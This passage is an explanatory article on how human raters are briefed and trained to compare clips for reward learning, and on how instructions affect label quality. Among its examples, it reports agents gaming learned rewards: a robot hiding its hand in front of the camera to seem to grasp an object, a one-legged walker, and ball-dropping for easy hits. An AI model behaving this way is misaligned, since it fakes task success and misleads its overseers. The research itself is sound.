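# How people are instructed and trained to label behaviour for reward learning, and what this does to label quality

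## What does a rater do, and how do the answers become a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. A reward function scores each moment of the agent's behaviour, and training adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the total score. Usually a programmer writes the reward function. In reward learning from human preferences, a rater instead watches two short clips of the agent and says which is better, and a neural network, the reward model, learns from many such answers to score behaviour on its own. Each recorded answer is a label. The labelling protocol covers what raters read beforehand, what they know about the task, which answers they may give and when they give them.

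*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that most later work follows. The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers trained AI agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the programmed reward.

### Why compare clips at all?

Suppose we want to train a robot to scramble an egg. The reward has to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, but nobody knows which function. A programmer can write a rough approximation, but training will increase this approximate reward whether or not the egg gets scrambled. DeepMind (2017) gave as one reason for the method that even a slightly wrong goal can lead to undesirable or dangerous behaviour.

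Demonstrations work well for many tasks, but they fail where a person cannot perform the behaviour, for example with a robot that has many joints and a very non-human body. Scoring the agent live is impractical because modern agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than a person can watch. To compare clips, a rater only has to recognise better behaviour, and a reward model trained on the comparisons then scores the footage that no rater watches. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because they found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

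Language models now write reward code that typically far surpasses what people write, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares six published methods for generating rewards. The process is still a cycle of proposing a reward, training a policy, looking at the result and revising. Somebody still has to judge the behaviour, because a policy can still score well while behaving badly. One policy trained on generated rewards scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

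### The training loop

In the 2017 system the work goes round in a circle:

1. The policy acts in its environment. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that the current reward model scores highly.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips out of the recorded behaviour and picks some for a rater. It keeps three reward models, draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and sends the pairs on which the three models' predictions differ most.
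3. The rater watches each pair and answers.
4. The reward models train on the answers collected so far. Their averaged score becomes the new reward for the policy.

These steps all run at the same time. Early clips show an untrained policy moving at random, and later ones show behaviour closer to the task. One rater may therefore see both aimless movement and subtle differences between two decent attempts. Christiano and colleagues call their rule for picking pairs a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

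### From an answer to a number

Raters in the 2017 experiments had four possible answers. The database keeps the two clips together with a pair of weights that sum to one:

| Answer | Weight on clip 1 | Weight on clip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | 1 | 0 |
| Clip 2 is better | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Can't tell | discarded | discarded |

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, and *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) both use this encoding unchanged. But *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) gave raters a "can't tell" option and stored it as half a vote for each clip, so the same answer can lead to a deleted pair in one dataset and a tie in another.

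To get from weights to a reward, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $R_1$ be the sum of the reward model's scores over every moment of clip 1, and $R_2$ the same for clip 2. The predicted chance that the rater prefers clip 1 is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

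Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. Training then looks for the scores that make the raters' actual answers least surprising, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1) \,\right]$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the stored weights and the sum runs over all labelled pairs.

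Take a pair where the reward model puts clip 1 ahead by exactly 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that the rater prefers clip 1. If the rater does, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater prefers clip 2, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The pull on the model is lopsided as well: an agreeing label pushes the two totals apart with a strength of 0.27, while a disagreeing label pushes them back together with a strength of 0.73. (A tie pulls the totals towards each other.)

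When the model's prediction is close to certain, a single disagreeing label produces a large loss. At a difference of 5 the loss is about 5, and the rater may simply have pressed the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. This caps the predicted chance at 95% and the loss from any single label at about 3. In the example with a difference of 1, the predicted chance falls only slightly, from 73% to 71%.

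Raters label the whole clip and never mark the moment that decided the label, so the network has to learn which moments deserve credit by fitting many clips at once. The sum also weights every moment equally, which assumes that raters do not care whether the good part comes early or late. Lee and colleagues doubt this, and built simulated raters that give more weight to the end of a clip.

The formula uses only the difference between the clips' scores, so adding the same amount to every moment's score doesn't change its predictions when the clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues rescale the scores to a standard average and spread before the policy trains on them. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses the same probability formula and loss, but adds the learned score to an engineer's or language model's first guess at the reward.

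### The 2017 set-up

Christiano and colleagues used seven Atari games and eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the agent controls a simple body such as a one-legged hopper or a two-jointed arm. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds for the games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, quoted in the next section, and then spent an average of 3 to 5 seconds on each pair of clips.

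Each robot task used 700 human labels and each game used 5,500, which took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The paper's estimated cost for 5,000 labels was about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Raters judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

Contractors who were new to both the environment and the algorithm labelled most of the robot tasks. An author labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. Authors also labelled the behaviours that had no programmed reward, including a backflip that took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

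The team altered the environments so that the agent could learn the goal only from the labels. They blacked out the score display in the games and stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because the score and the early endings could both reveal the goal. They also removed a penalty on large torques from the robots' programmed rewards, because raters cannot see torque in a video and their labels could not have reproduced that penalty.

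With 700 labels, the robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the programmed reward. Human labels were also compared with labels from a synthetic labeller, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher programmed reward. Depending on the robot task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. On most games, they did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results average five runs for the robots and three for the games, so small differences could be due to chance.

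Few groups have since paid for labelling on this scale. Most robotics research on human preferences replaces the people with a programmed reward because of the cost, as *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) observes. When studies do use human labels, the labels often come from the researchers themselves. For *CLARIFY* (2025), the researchers gave 20 to 100 labels per run on clips of 1.5 seconds. But human labels can also come from larger groups of recruited people. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics, and Metcalf and colleagues collected answers from 2,033 people, with 50 of them judging every pair.

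### What counts as a good label?

Researchers measure label quality in four ways.

*Match with experts* is the share of pairs on which a rater gives the same answer as someone who knows the task well, usually a researcher. Yuan and colleagues had experts label clips from a simulated left turn in traffic, and their best group of crowd workers reached 98% agreement with them. The highest achievable match is often much lower because experts disagree with one another. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where people compared text summaries, the researchers agreed with one another on only about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, rising to 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Raters on that project matched the researchers 77% of the time, a respectable score given how often the researchers disagreed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023)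 reports this figure and warns that perfect labels are often impossible on subjective tasks.

*Match with a synthetic labeller* compares people's labels with those from the programmed reward instead of an expert's. It takes little effort and is exact, but it works only on tasks that already have a programmed reward. Metcalf and colleagues asked their crowd to judge the same random-looking clips of a two-legged figure for how well it stood, walked and ran. The majority answer matched the synthetic one on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Some of the mismatch arose because people often called ties on these clips and the synthetic labeller never did.

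*Inter-rater agreement* needs no reference answer. It is how often different raters answer alike, and researchers often correct it for luck with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If raters choose each of two answers equally often, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so raters who agree on 80% have a kappa of 0.6.

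*Return of the resulting policy* measures the trained agent's behaviour rather than the labels themselves. Lee and colleagues calculate a normalised return by dividing the reward earned by the preference-trained agent by the reward earned by an agent trained directly on the programmed reward. A value of 1 means that the two agents earned the same reward. Factors other than the labels also affect this number, including the learning algorithm and the choice of pairs.

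These measures can give different results because each compares the labels with something different. Raters who share a misunderstanding, or a bad camera angle, will agree with each other and all be wrong. In an early example from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. More raters would not have helped, so OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a milder case. Its two raters' scores for whether a task was achieved had a correlation of 0.83 with each other. On simulated humanoids, however, their scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the benchmark's, partly because speed is hard to judge from video when the gait is poor.

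Human labels can disagree with the programmed reward without making the policy worse. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the programmed reward on 60% and 55% of pairs in two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, which is worse than chance. Yet when Yuan and colleagues trained policies on crowd labels for the same two tasks, the policies performed about as well as those trained on synthetic labels. This may be because the policies learn from recorded behaviour that is already fairly good, which would help them under almost any reward.

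Metcalf and colleagues compared three of the measures. After the first round of labels, human labels for running matched the synthetic labeller's least, but running also had the smallest gap in normalised return (1.01 with human labels, 0.96 with synthetic). Walking had the highest match and the largest gap (0.87 with human labels, 0.69 with synthetic). Over the whole of training, agreement between raters rose from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, while the policies trained on their labels went from slightly ahead of those trained on synthetic labels to clearly behind. Three tasks with one simulated body can't establish a general rule, but they do show that agreement is not a reliable stand-in for the quality of the final behaviour.

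An average can also hide which pairs the raters got right. Bakshi and Bose labelled 300 pairs of clips of a simulated arm opening a drawer. They could not tell 55 of the pairs apart. On the rest, they matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time, or about 80% if the undecided pairs count as misses. The reward model predicted held-out labels with 97% accuracy, but when a planner searched hard at every step for the actions the model scored highest, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The undecided pairs turned out to be the ones that mattered. When the model was trained with all 300 pairs in their true order, the arm opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but with only the decided pairs in true order, it never did. Under the gentlest search setting, however, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the model trained on the human labels, so whether labels are good enough depends partly on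 how hard the planner optimises against the reward model.

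## What were raters told to look for?

For every task, Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to count only events they actually saw. For each robot or game, the researchers added a line or two explaining what "better" meant.

The restriction to visible events prevents raters from labelling a clip according to what they expect to happen next. A rater who watches a robot pitch forward at high speed may expect a fall and mark the clip down. But the fall comes after the clip ends, so the reward model receives only frames of a robot moving forward quickly, labelled as bad. Rating expected events also counts them twice, because the learning algorithm already adds up the rewards that follow each action.

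### The robots

Raters judged each robot on a main criterion. For the Hopper, the Walker and the Ant, they also had a tie-breaker, which they used only when the two clips were roughly equal on that criterion.

| Robot | Main criterion | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | The centre moves right; moving left is worse than staying put | Higher centre |
| Walker (two legs) | The centre moves right | Higher centre |
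| Swimmer | The centre moves right as fast as possible | None |
| Cheetah | The robot moves right as fast as possible | None |
| Ant (four legs) | The robot stands upright or, failing that, holds its centre as high as possible | Faster to the right |
| Reacher (arm) | The green dot on the arm stays close to the red dot | None |
| Pendulum | The pendulum points roughly up | None |
| Double pendulum | Both pendulums point roughly up and the cart stays near the middle of its track | None |

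The "centre" is a named point on the body, such as the joint where the Walker's three limbs meet. Without a named point, a rater who watches the foot and one who watches the hip could disagree about the same clip, because a robot can swing a foot far to the right without travelling in that direction.

The Hopper rule about moving left is useful early in training, when the policy moves at random and neither clip shows anything good. Raters still have to rank the two clips, and without the rule some might reward movement in any direction.

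The height tie-breaker probably stands in for the early episode endings, which the researchers had replaced with a penalty for falling. The agent had to learn about this penalty from the labels. Unlike a synthetic labeller, a rater can't get the penalty from the program, but can see how high the robot's centre is.

For Reacher, raters also had to prefer an arm that stays at a middling distance from the target throughout the clip over one that is near for a while and then far. This sentence changes the shape of the reward. Suppose one arm spends half the clip on the target and half of it 10 cm away, while another stays 5 cm away throughout. If the reward is minus the distance, both clips average −5 and tie. If the reward is minus the squared distance, the wandering arm averages −50 and the steady arm −25, so the steady arm wins as the rule requires. The penalty therefore has to grow faster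 than the distance does. (The double pendulum has a similar rule about height.)

"Roughly tied" is the weak spot in these rules, because it has no number attached and can lead a careful rater in a circle. Take three Hopper clips:

| Clip | Distance moved right | Height of centre |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | 1.2 m |
| B | 1.2 m | 1.1 m |
| C | 1.4 m | 1.0 m |

A rater who treats distance gaps under 0.3 m as ties prefers clip A to B, and B to C, because the preferred clip is higher each time. But the rater prefers C to A because C went 0.4 m further. The Bradley-Terry model gives each clip a single total, and no three totals can satisfy all three labels. The best fit makes the totals equal, so the labels cancel out.

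### The games

Contractors played each Atari game for five minutes before labelling. Their guide then listed events to reward and events to punish:

| Game | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Shooting enemy ships | Getting shot (*very bad*) |
| Breakout | Hitting the ball with the paddle, breaking blocks | Letting the ball fall off the screen |
| Enduro | Passing cars | Getting passed |
| Pong | Knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle | Letting it past your own paddle |
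| Q*bert | Changing the colour of blocks | Jumping off the side or running into enemies (*very bad*) |
| Seaquest | Shooting fish and submarines, picking up divers | Running out of air or getting hit (*very bad*) |
| Space Invaders | Shooting enemy ships | Getting shot (*very bad*) |

The label "very bad" helps raters judge clips that contain both good and bad events. If the agent shoots two ships and then gets shot, a rater who only counts events would favour the clip. But the agent also loses all the points it might have earned after its death, which don't appear in a 1.7-second clip. Marking deaths as very bad partly accounts for this loss, though nobody told the human raters how many enemy ships a death was worth. The synthetic labeller similarly applied a penalty at the end of an episode in every game except Pong, and the Pong instructions for human raters also list nothing as very bad.

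Raters also had to ignore how the agent got into its situation, so an agent earned no credit for having more lives or being on a later level. Clips start from different points in the game, and the reward model for Atari scores only the last four frames. If raters favoured later levels, the reward model could learn to score the scenery of those levels highly, whatever the agent did there.

Under the guide, raters were to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when it began. But if the clip showed the death, or might contain even one frame of it, it was "definitely bad". The agent can't do anything once it is dead, so punishing the frames that follow would teach it nothing about what killed it. The useful frames are those just before the death, and they mattered more than usual because Christiano and colleagues had also stopped telling the agent when it lost a life, which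 left the labels as its only evidence that dying was bad.

### Matching the instructions to the environments

Blacking out the score was not enough in two of the games, so the researchers also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Points in Enduro build up at a rate proportional to the car's speed, according to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by several of the same researchers. A visible speedometer would therefore have come close to displaying the reward.

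Removing the torque penalties addressed the opposite problem, which was that raters could not learn about this part of the programmed reward from either the clips or the instructions.

### How the Uni-RLHF instructions differ

The crowd workers recruited by Yuan and colleagues for Uni-RLHF answered a slightly different question: which video is more helpful for achieving the agent's goal? Their instructions were also longer. For the Walker, the goal was to move as far right as possible "while minimizing energy costs", and raters then worked through these rules:

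1. If one robot walks normally and the other is about to fall or walks abnormally, for instance by slipping or using only one leg, the normal walker wins, even if it covers less ground.
2. If both walk normally, the one that goes further wins.
3. If both walk abnormally, the one that keeps a normal posture for longer or goes further wins.
4. If none of this settles it, raters may call the clips equal.

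The rules for Hopper and Cheetah were much the same. The wording follows earlier instructions in *Preference Transformer*, for which Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labelled the clips themselves.

The normal-gait rule addresses a known failure. In experiments for *PEBBLE* (2021), a method for learning from fewer labels, a Walker trained on a benchmark's programmed reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg. It learned to walk on both legs when trained with 200 comparisons from the researchers. Raters who care only about distance would have no reason to object to the one-legged gait.

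But "about to fall" is a forecast, which the 2017 raters were told to avoid. Yuan and colleagues' clips for these robots last four seconds rather than 1.5, so raters see more of the movement, but they can still reasonably disagree about whether a stumbling robot will recover.

The phrase about energy is harder to defend. Kim and colleagues define the energy cost as the size of the action commands sent to the robot, which is one of the terms in the benchmark's reward. A rater may notice flailing limbs but cannot see motor commands in a video. None of the four rules mentions energy. Yuan and colleagues thus put into the instructions roughly what Christiano and colleagues had removed from the reward because raters could not see it.

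For three of the Atari games, Breakout, Enduro and Q*bert, crowd workers had to prefer the clip that scored more points. The 2017 guide listed events and did not mention points. Judging clips by points ties the labels more closely to the programmed reward, which is convenient for a benchmark but unhelpful for a task that has no score.

The driving rules contain numbers. On a straight three-lane road, raters applied these rules in order:

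1. A car that reaches the end beats one that doesn't, and a car that leaves the road or crashes loses to one that doesn't.
2. If the average speeds differ by more than 3 metres per second, the faster car wins.
3. If only one car stays consistently in the lane that leads to the goal, it wins.
4. If the cars spent similar time in that lane and their speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second, raters may call the clips equal.

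Numbers make "roughly tied" precise, but they are hard for a viewer to apply. Over five seconds, a difference of 3 metres per second opens a gap of 15 metres, or about three car lengths. A difference of 0.2 metres per second opens a gap of one metre, which is hard to spot when the two clips show different traffic. The rules also don't cover the case where both cars keep to the right lane and one is faster by 1 metre per second. Most raters would presumably choose the faster car, since the goal was to arrive quickly.

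### One pair of Walker clips, two answers

Suppose a Walker in clip A hops on one leg, stays upright and covers 2 metres. In clip B, a Walker uses both legs normally and covers 1.2 metres.

Raters who follow the two sets of instructions exactly will give this pair opposite labels. A rater using the 2017 rules picks A because its centre moved further to the right. The 80 cm difference is too large to count as a rough tie, so the rater doesn't consider the height of the centre. A rater using the Uni-RLHF rules picks B, because walking on one leg is abnormal and those rules rank a normal gait above distance.

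The two labels imply different rewards. Say that the reward gives one point per metre and a bonus of $g$ points to a clip with a normal gait. The 2017 label then requires

$$2 > 1.2 + g, \quad \text{so} \quad g < 0.8$$

while the Uni-RLHF label requires $g > 0.8$. The Uni-RLHF rule in fact demands much more than that, because it holds however far the abnormal robot gets. If some one-legged hop in the dataset beats a normal walk by 3 metres, $g$ has to be more than 3.

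A third wording gives the same answer as the 2017 rules on this pair, but for a different reason. For *S-EPOA* (2024), a study of clips that are hard to tell apart, the researchers labelled Walker clips first by whether the robot was upright and then by its speed to the right, which is almost word for word the 2017 rule for the Ant. Both robots in our pair are upright, so the faster one, A, wins. If A's robot had instead lunged 2 metres and spent the clip sprawled on the ground, B would win under the S-EPOA rule, but A would still win under the 2017 Walker rule.

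These differences complicate any comparison between human and synthetic labels. Kim and colleagues found high rates of disagreement between the two on all their tasks, and concluded that the synthetic labeller does not account for the context of the behaviour. In one of their examples, it prefers an Ant that is closer to the goal but has flipped over. But they had instructed raters to mark down a fallen Ant even if it was closer to the goal. Some of the disagreement therefore came from the instructions, though raters may also have noticed other context for themselves.

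### How instructions changed what the agent learned

The Ant is the clearest case of a written rule improving the result. Human labels did significantly better than synthetic ones on this task, which was unusual among the robots in the 2017 study. Christiano and colleagues put this down to the instruction to prefer a robot that was "standing upright". The rule acted as *reward shaping*, which gives extra reward for intermediate steps that make the final goal easier to learn.

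The programmed reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. This may be because of the second half of the rule, under which a rater who sees two fallen Ants prefers the one whose centre is higher, so a fallen robot gets credit for starting to get up. A simple bonus for being upright gives no credit until the robot is upright. This explanation is plausible but not established, because nobody repeated the experiment without the upright rule and the human result comes from a single run.

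In Enduro, the instructions told raters to reward passing cars, but the raters tended to reward any progress towards passing one, and this shaping helped the agent learn. An agent that explores at random rarely passes a car, so A3C, the learning algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for the games, made little headway when trained on the game's actual score. The agent trained on human labels did better.

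Later results suggest that this advantage depended on the algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues used a different algorithm, DQN, and their agent scored about 1,600 on Enduro with synthetic labels and no demonstrations, while the 2017 system had scored 0 with synthetic labels. Yuan and colleagues trained agents on recorded play, so the agents didn't have to discover overtaking by chance. Those agents scored almost the same with human labels (191.5 points) as with synthetic ones (189.5). Crediting partial progress seems to help most when the agent would otherwise hardly ever succeed.

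Raters' own additions can also do damage. Ibarz and colleagues used contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and, as in 2017, told them to judge only the outcomes they could see. Human labels did better than synthetic ones in just one of the nine games, BeamRider. They did clearly worse in three, partly because the raters tried to shape the reward:

- *Pong and Breakout.* Raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. For the agent, it was then sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. The 2017 guide for Breakout happens to list hitting the ball before breaking the blocks, so if these contractors read the same line, the text may have encouraged them. The Pong line doesn't mention returning the ball at all.
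- *Montezuma's Revenge.* Raters punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. A general ruling that deaths are "definitely bad" works well in a shooting game. It works badly in a game where the agent has to take risks to get anywhere. (This game is also unusually sensitive to labelling mistakes, which explain part of the poor result.)

Ibarz and colleagues also noticed that raters preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The raters meant this to help, but it trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

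A rater who goes beyond the written instructions may improve on them, as in Enduro, or spoil the result, as in Pong. The main argument for more detailed rules is that it is hard to know in advance which will happen.

The 2017 instructions contain one more Enduro task, called "even mode", in which the agent should neither pass other cars nor let them pass. Having no cars around is also fine. After roughly 1,300 comparisons, the agent learned to stay almost exactly level with other cars for a substantial part of the episode, although changes in the background disrupted this. The game and training settings were the same as before, and a clip of the car passing three others is excellent under the ordinary instructions but bad under these, so the goal has to come from the labels. The researchers gave these labels themselves, so the experiment shows that the agent can learn a different goal from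 comparisons, but not that contractors would have understood that goal from the two lines of text.

### Do detailed rules bring back the hand-written reward?

Short instructions leave gaps that different raters fill differently. Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between contractors working on the same run as one possible reason human labels did slightly worse than synthetic ones on most of the games. More detailed rules should reduce this inconsistency. But whoever adds a rule is deciding part of the goal before seeing the behaviour, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

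The driving task shows how close the two can get. Yuan and colleagues also wrote a reward function for it, with eight terms that they settled on after several revisions. The car earns one point for each metre it travels and 0.3 points for each time step it spends in the lane that leads to the goal. A time step lasts a tenth of a second, so being in that lane earns 3 points per second, the same as driving 3 metres per second faster.

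Under the raters' rules, if neither car has crashed or arrived and only one is in the right lane, the car in the wrong lane wins only if it is more than 3 metres per second faster. The hand-written reward trades lane position against speed at the same rate, so crowd workers who applied these rules were computing part of that reward by eye, whether or not Yuan and colleagues intended it.

The rules and the reward function differ on accidents. The reward function subtracts 40 points for a collision, which 40 metres of travel would offset. Under the raters' rules, a car that avoids a crash always ranks above one that crashes, however fast the second car goes. Raters can be told in one sentence to rank safety first, whereas a sum of points needs someone to choose a large enough penalty.

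The crowd's labels did no worse than the hand-written reward overall:

| Driving task | Success with hand-written reward | Success with synthetic labels | Success with crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Straight road, aggressive traffic | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Left turn at a junction | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 63% | 71% |

Crowd labels gave better results only on the left turn. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the car trained on the hand-written reward runs into the vehicle in front, while the car trained on crowd labels stops and waits. The synthetic labels were generated from the same hand-written reward and did no better than it on this task, so the improvement must come from people's judgements or from how their rules ranked safety, rather than from the use of comparisons. Each result comes from three training runs, so the smaller differences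 are weak evidence.

Detailed instructions also need testing and correction, as reward code does. Yuan and colleagues checked labels while the work was under way, collected the common problems and revised the task descriptions. Parts of the programmed reward can also end up in the instructions. The Cheetah instructions for *S-EPOA* tell raters that the exact value of "RUN SPEED" is unknown but that faster is preferable. RUN SPEED is a constant in the benchmark's reward code, and someone who only wanted a robot to run would have no reason to mention it.

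*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human rater with a language model to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. The researchers described three criteria in ordinary language: how well the robot follows the commanded speed, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves. The language model compares pairs of clips on each criterion separately. It receives the robot's recorded states instead of a video, so it can use information that a viewer cannot see, such as the change in motor commands from one moment to the next. Policies trained this way matched or beat those trained on an expert's ten-term reward function.

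This is good evidence that written criteria can replace reward equations, at least for walking. But the criteria are much more detailed than "better things happen" or the line about moving right that raters were given in 2017. Chen and colleagues' text specifies that preference should fall smoothly as speed errors grow, that larger errors should count more strongly, and that no single moment should rule out a clip. This comes close to describing the bell-shaped speed term in the expert's reward. The criteria also include little vertical motion and low rolling and pitching speeds, which are terms in that reward too.

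Splitting the judgement into three also means someone must decide how much each part matters. Chen and colleagues chose these weights by hand. They set speed tracking to 1.5 and stability to 1.0 on every terrain, and smoothness to 0.1 on flat ground and hills and 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. Some task-specific reward design therefore remains, because the smoothness weight changes with the terrain, although the descriptions stay the same.

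## Do raters need to know the task, and how are they trained?

Written instructions only help a rater who can follow what is happening on the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore told their Atari contractors to spend five minutes exploring the game online before labelling, under a heading that began with the word "IMPORTANT". They explained that short clips often don't show clearly what a game is about, especially to someone who has never played it. Five minutes of play adds less than 2% to the work of a rater who then labels for five hours.

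### What can five minutes of play teach?

Raters can know or not know three different things about a task. The game Q*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes, has examples of each:

- *The goal* is what counts as better. In Q*bert, it is to change the colour of the cubes and stay alive.
- *The environment* is how the game works. The 2017 guide called jumping off the side of the pyramid very bad. But discs float beside the pyramid, and a character that jumps onto one rides safely back to the top. A rater who doesn't know about the discs will punish a good escape.
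- *Good play* is what a strong performance looks like. A skilled player lets the snake get close before jumping to a disc, so that the snake follows and falls off. To a rater who doesn't know this trick, waiting for the snake looks reckless.

Raters mostly learn how the environment works from five minutes of play. The written guide already states the goal, and hardly anyone gets good at a game in that time.

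Knowing the environment also helps raters compare clips. The two clips in a pair usually start from different situations, which Christiano and colleagues admit makes people's answers harder to interpret. A rater who has played the game can more easily separate what the agent did during the clip from what was already on the screen when it began.

The 2017 rules told raters to count only the events they saw. Skilled players may find this hard to do, because they will see that one position is better than another before anything has happened.

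The robot instructions had no practice step, although the contractors were new to these environments too. Christiano and colleagues don't explain the difference, but an obvious practical reason is that hardly anyone could steer a four-legged robot joint by joint, whereas anyone can play Pong with a keyboard. Practice is therefore hardest to arrange for tasks that people can't perform themselves, which are the tasks that most need comparisons.

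People who rate robot movement may also need less practice, because everyone has seen people walk, stumble and fall. Yuan and colleagues trained a simulated Walker whose gait they could set to be more or less human-like. They showed five people videos made at three settings, without saying which was which. All five correctly picked the most human-like gait, and four picked the least. The judgement evidently came easily, though the settings were far apart and the group was tiny.

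For their own Atari tasks, Yuan and colleagues asked crowd workers to play for at least ten minutes, double the five minutes that Christiano and colleagues had specified. The instructions for each game, however, only recommended watching a video of the game and trying it for ten minutes. Neither group reports checking whether raters did so, and raters may not have practised for as long as intended.

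### Why did Q*bert fail in 2017 and work later?

Q*bert was the clearest failure among the 2017 games, as the agent trained with human labels never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of Q*bert "can be confusing and difficult to evaluate".

The synthetic labels support this explanation. The agent trained on them learned slowly but eventually performed almost as well as one trained on the game's own score. The synthetic labeller also judged 1.7-second clips, so that length was enough for a program with access to the score. People had to work out what had happened from the picture, with the score blacked out.

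But this was a single run, and the failure could equally have come from inconsistent or unevenly paced labelling. The contractors also had instructions to play for five minutes first, and if they followed them, that was not enough to prevent the failure.

In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, human labels for Q*bert worked well:

| Source of the reward | Average Q*bert score over three runs | Standard deviation |
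|---|---|---|
| The game's own score | 11,013 | 1,656 |
| Synthetic labels | 8,171 | 2,388 |
| Crowd labels | 11,302 | 314 |

It would be tempting to credit the longer practice, but almost everything else about the experiment had changed as well:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Play before labelling | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Worked examples | None described | Five, with analysis |
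| Check against expert answers | None described | Yes |
| What raters look for | Listed good and bad events | More points |
| Score display | Blacked out | No masking described |
| Clip length | 1.7 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Number of labels | 5,500 | 2,000 |
| Where the clips come from | An agent that starts from random play | Recordings of a partly trained agent |
| Learning algorithm | A2C, which learns by playing | CQL, which learns from recordings |
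| Runs with human labels | 1 | 3 |

The recordings are probably the most important difference. The 2017 agent had to discover how to clear a level, guided by a reward model that was still learning. The later agent learned from recordings that another agent had made between its 9 millionth and 10 millionth training steps, so it could copy moves that already worked. CQL (conservative Q-learning) also steers the policy away from actions that don't appear in the recordings. Even a rough reward model might be good enough under these conditions.

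Both agents used the same recordings, so the recordings can't explain why crowd labels beat synthetic ones. The gap could be due to chance. With only three runs each and a wide spread among the synthetic runs, a gap this large would appear about 15% of the time even if the two kinds of label were equally good. The synthetic labels were also a weak baseline in this set-up. On Breakout, training on them gave an average score of 3, compared with 80 for training on the game's own score.

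If the points counter was visible, a rater looking for the clip with more points could have answered by comparing the numbers, without understanding Q*bert.

So the two Q*bert results do not show whether ten minutes of play is better than five, or whether play helps at all. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign raters to play for zero, five or ten minutes, have them all label the same clips, and compare the labels.

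### Do worked examples and filters help?

Yuan and colleagues tested two other parts of their training directly. They chose the left turn in traffic, and experts first labelled 300 clips to provide reference answers. Five crowd workers then each labelled 100 clips under three conditions:

1. They read only the task description.
2. They also saw five examples labelled by experts, with a detailed analysis of each.
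3. The researchers also applied a filter. They mixed in a few items for which they had expert answers, and threw out labels that fell below a set level of accuracy on those items.

Each addition improved accuracy significantly, and under the third condition the labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time.

The worked examples probably taught raters more about the goal than about the environment. Under the rules for the left turn, raters compared safety and arrival first, then average speed, and could call a tie only when the speeds were nearly equal. An example with analysis shows how to apply these rules in order and what a close case looks like. The crowd workers were aged 18 to 45 and had presumably all seen cars turn at a junction. Five examples might teach much less to someone who has never seen Q*bert.

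A filter can raise accuracy without teaching anyone anything. Suppose half of a crowd gets 95% of pairs right and the other half gets 70% right. Everyone labels 20 check items, and the researchers keep only people who get at least 18 right. The chances of passing are

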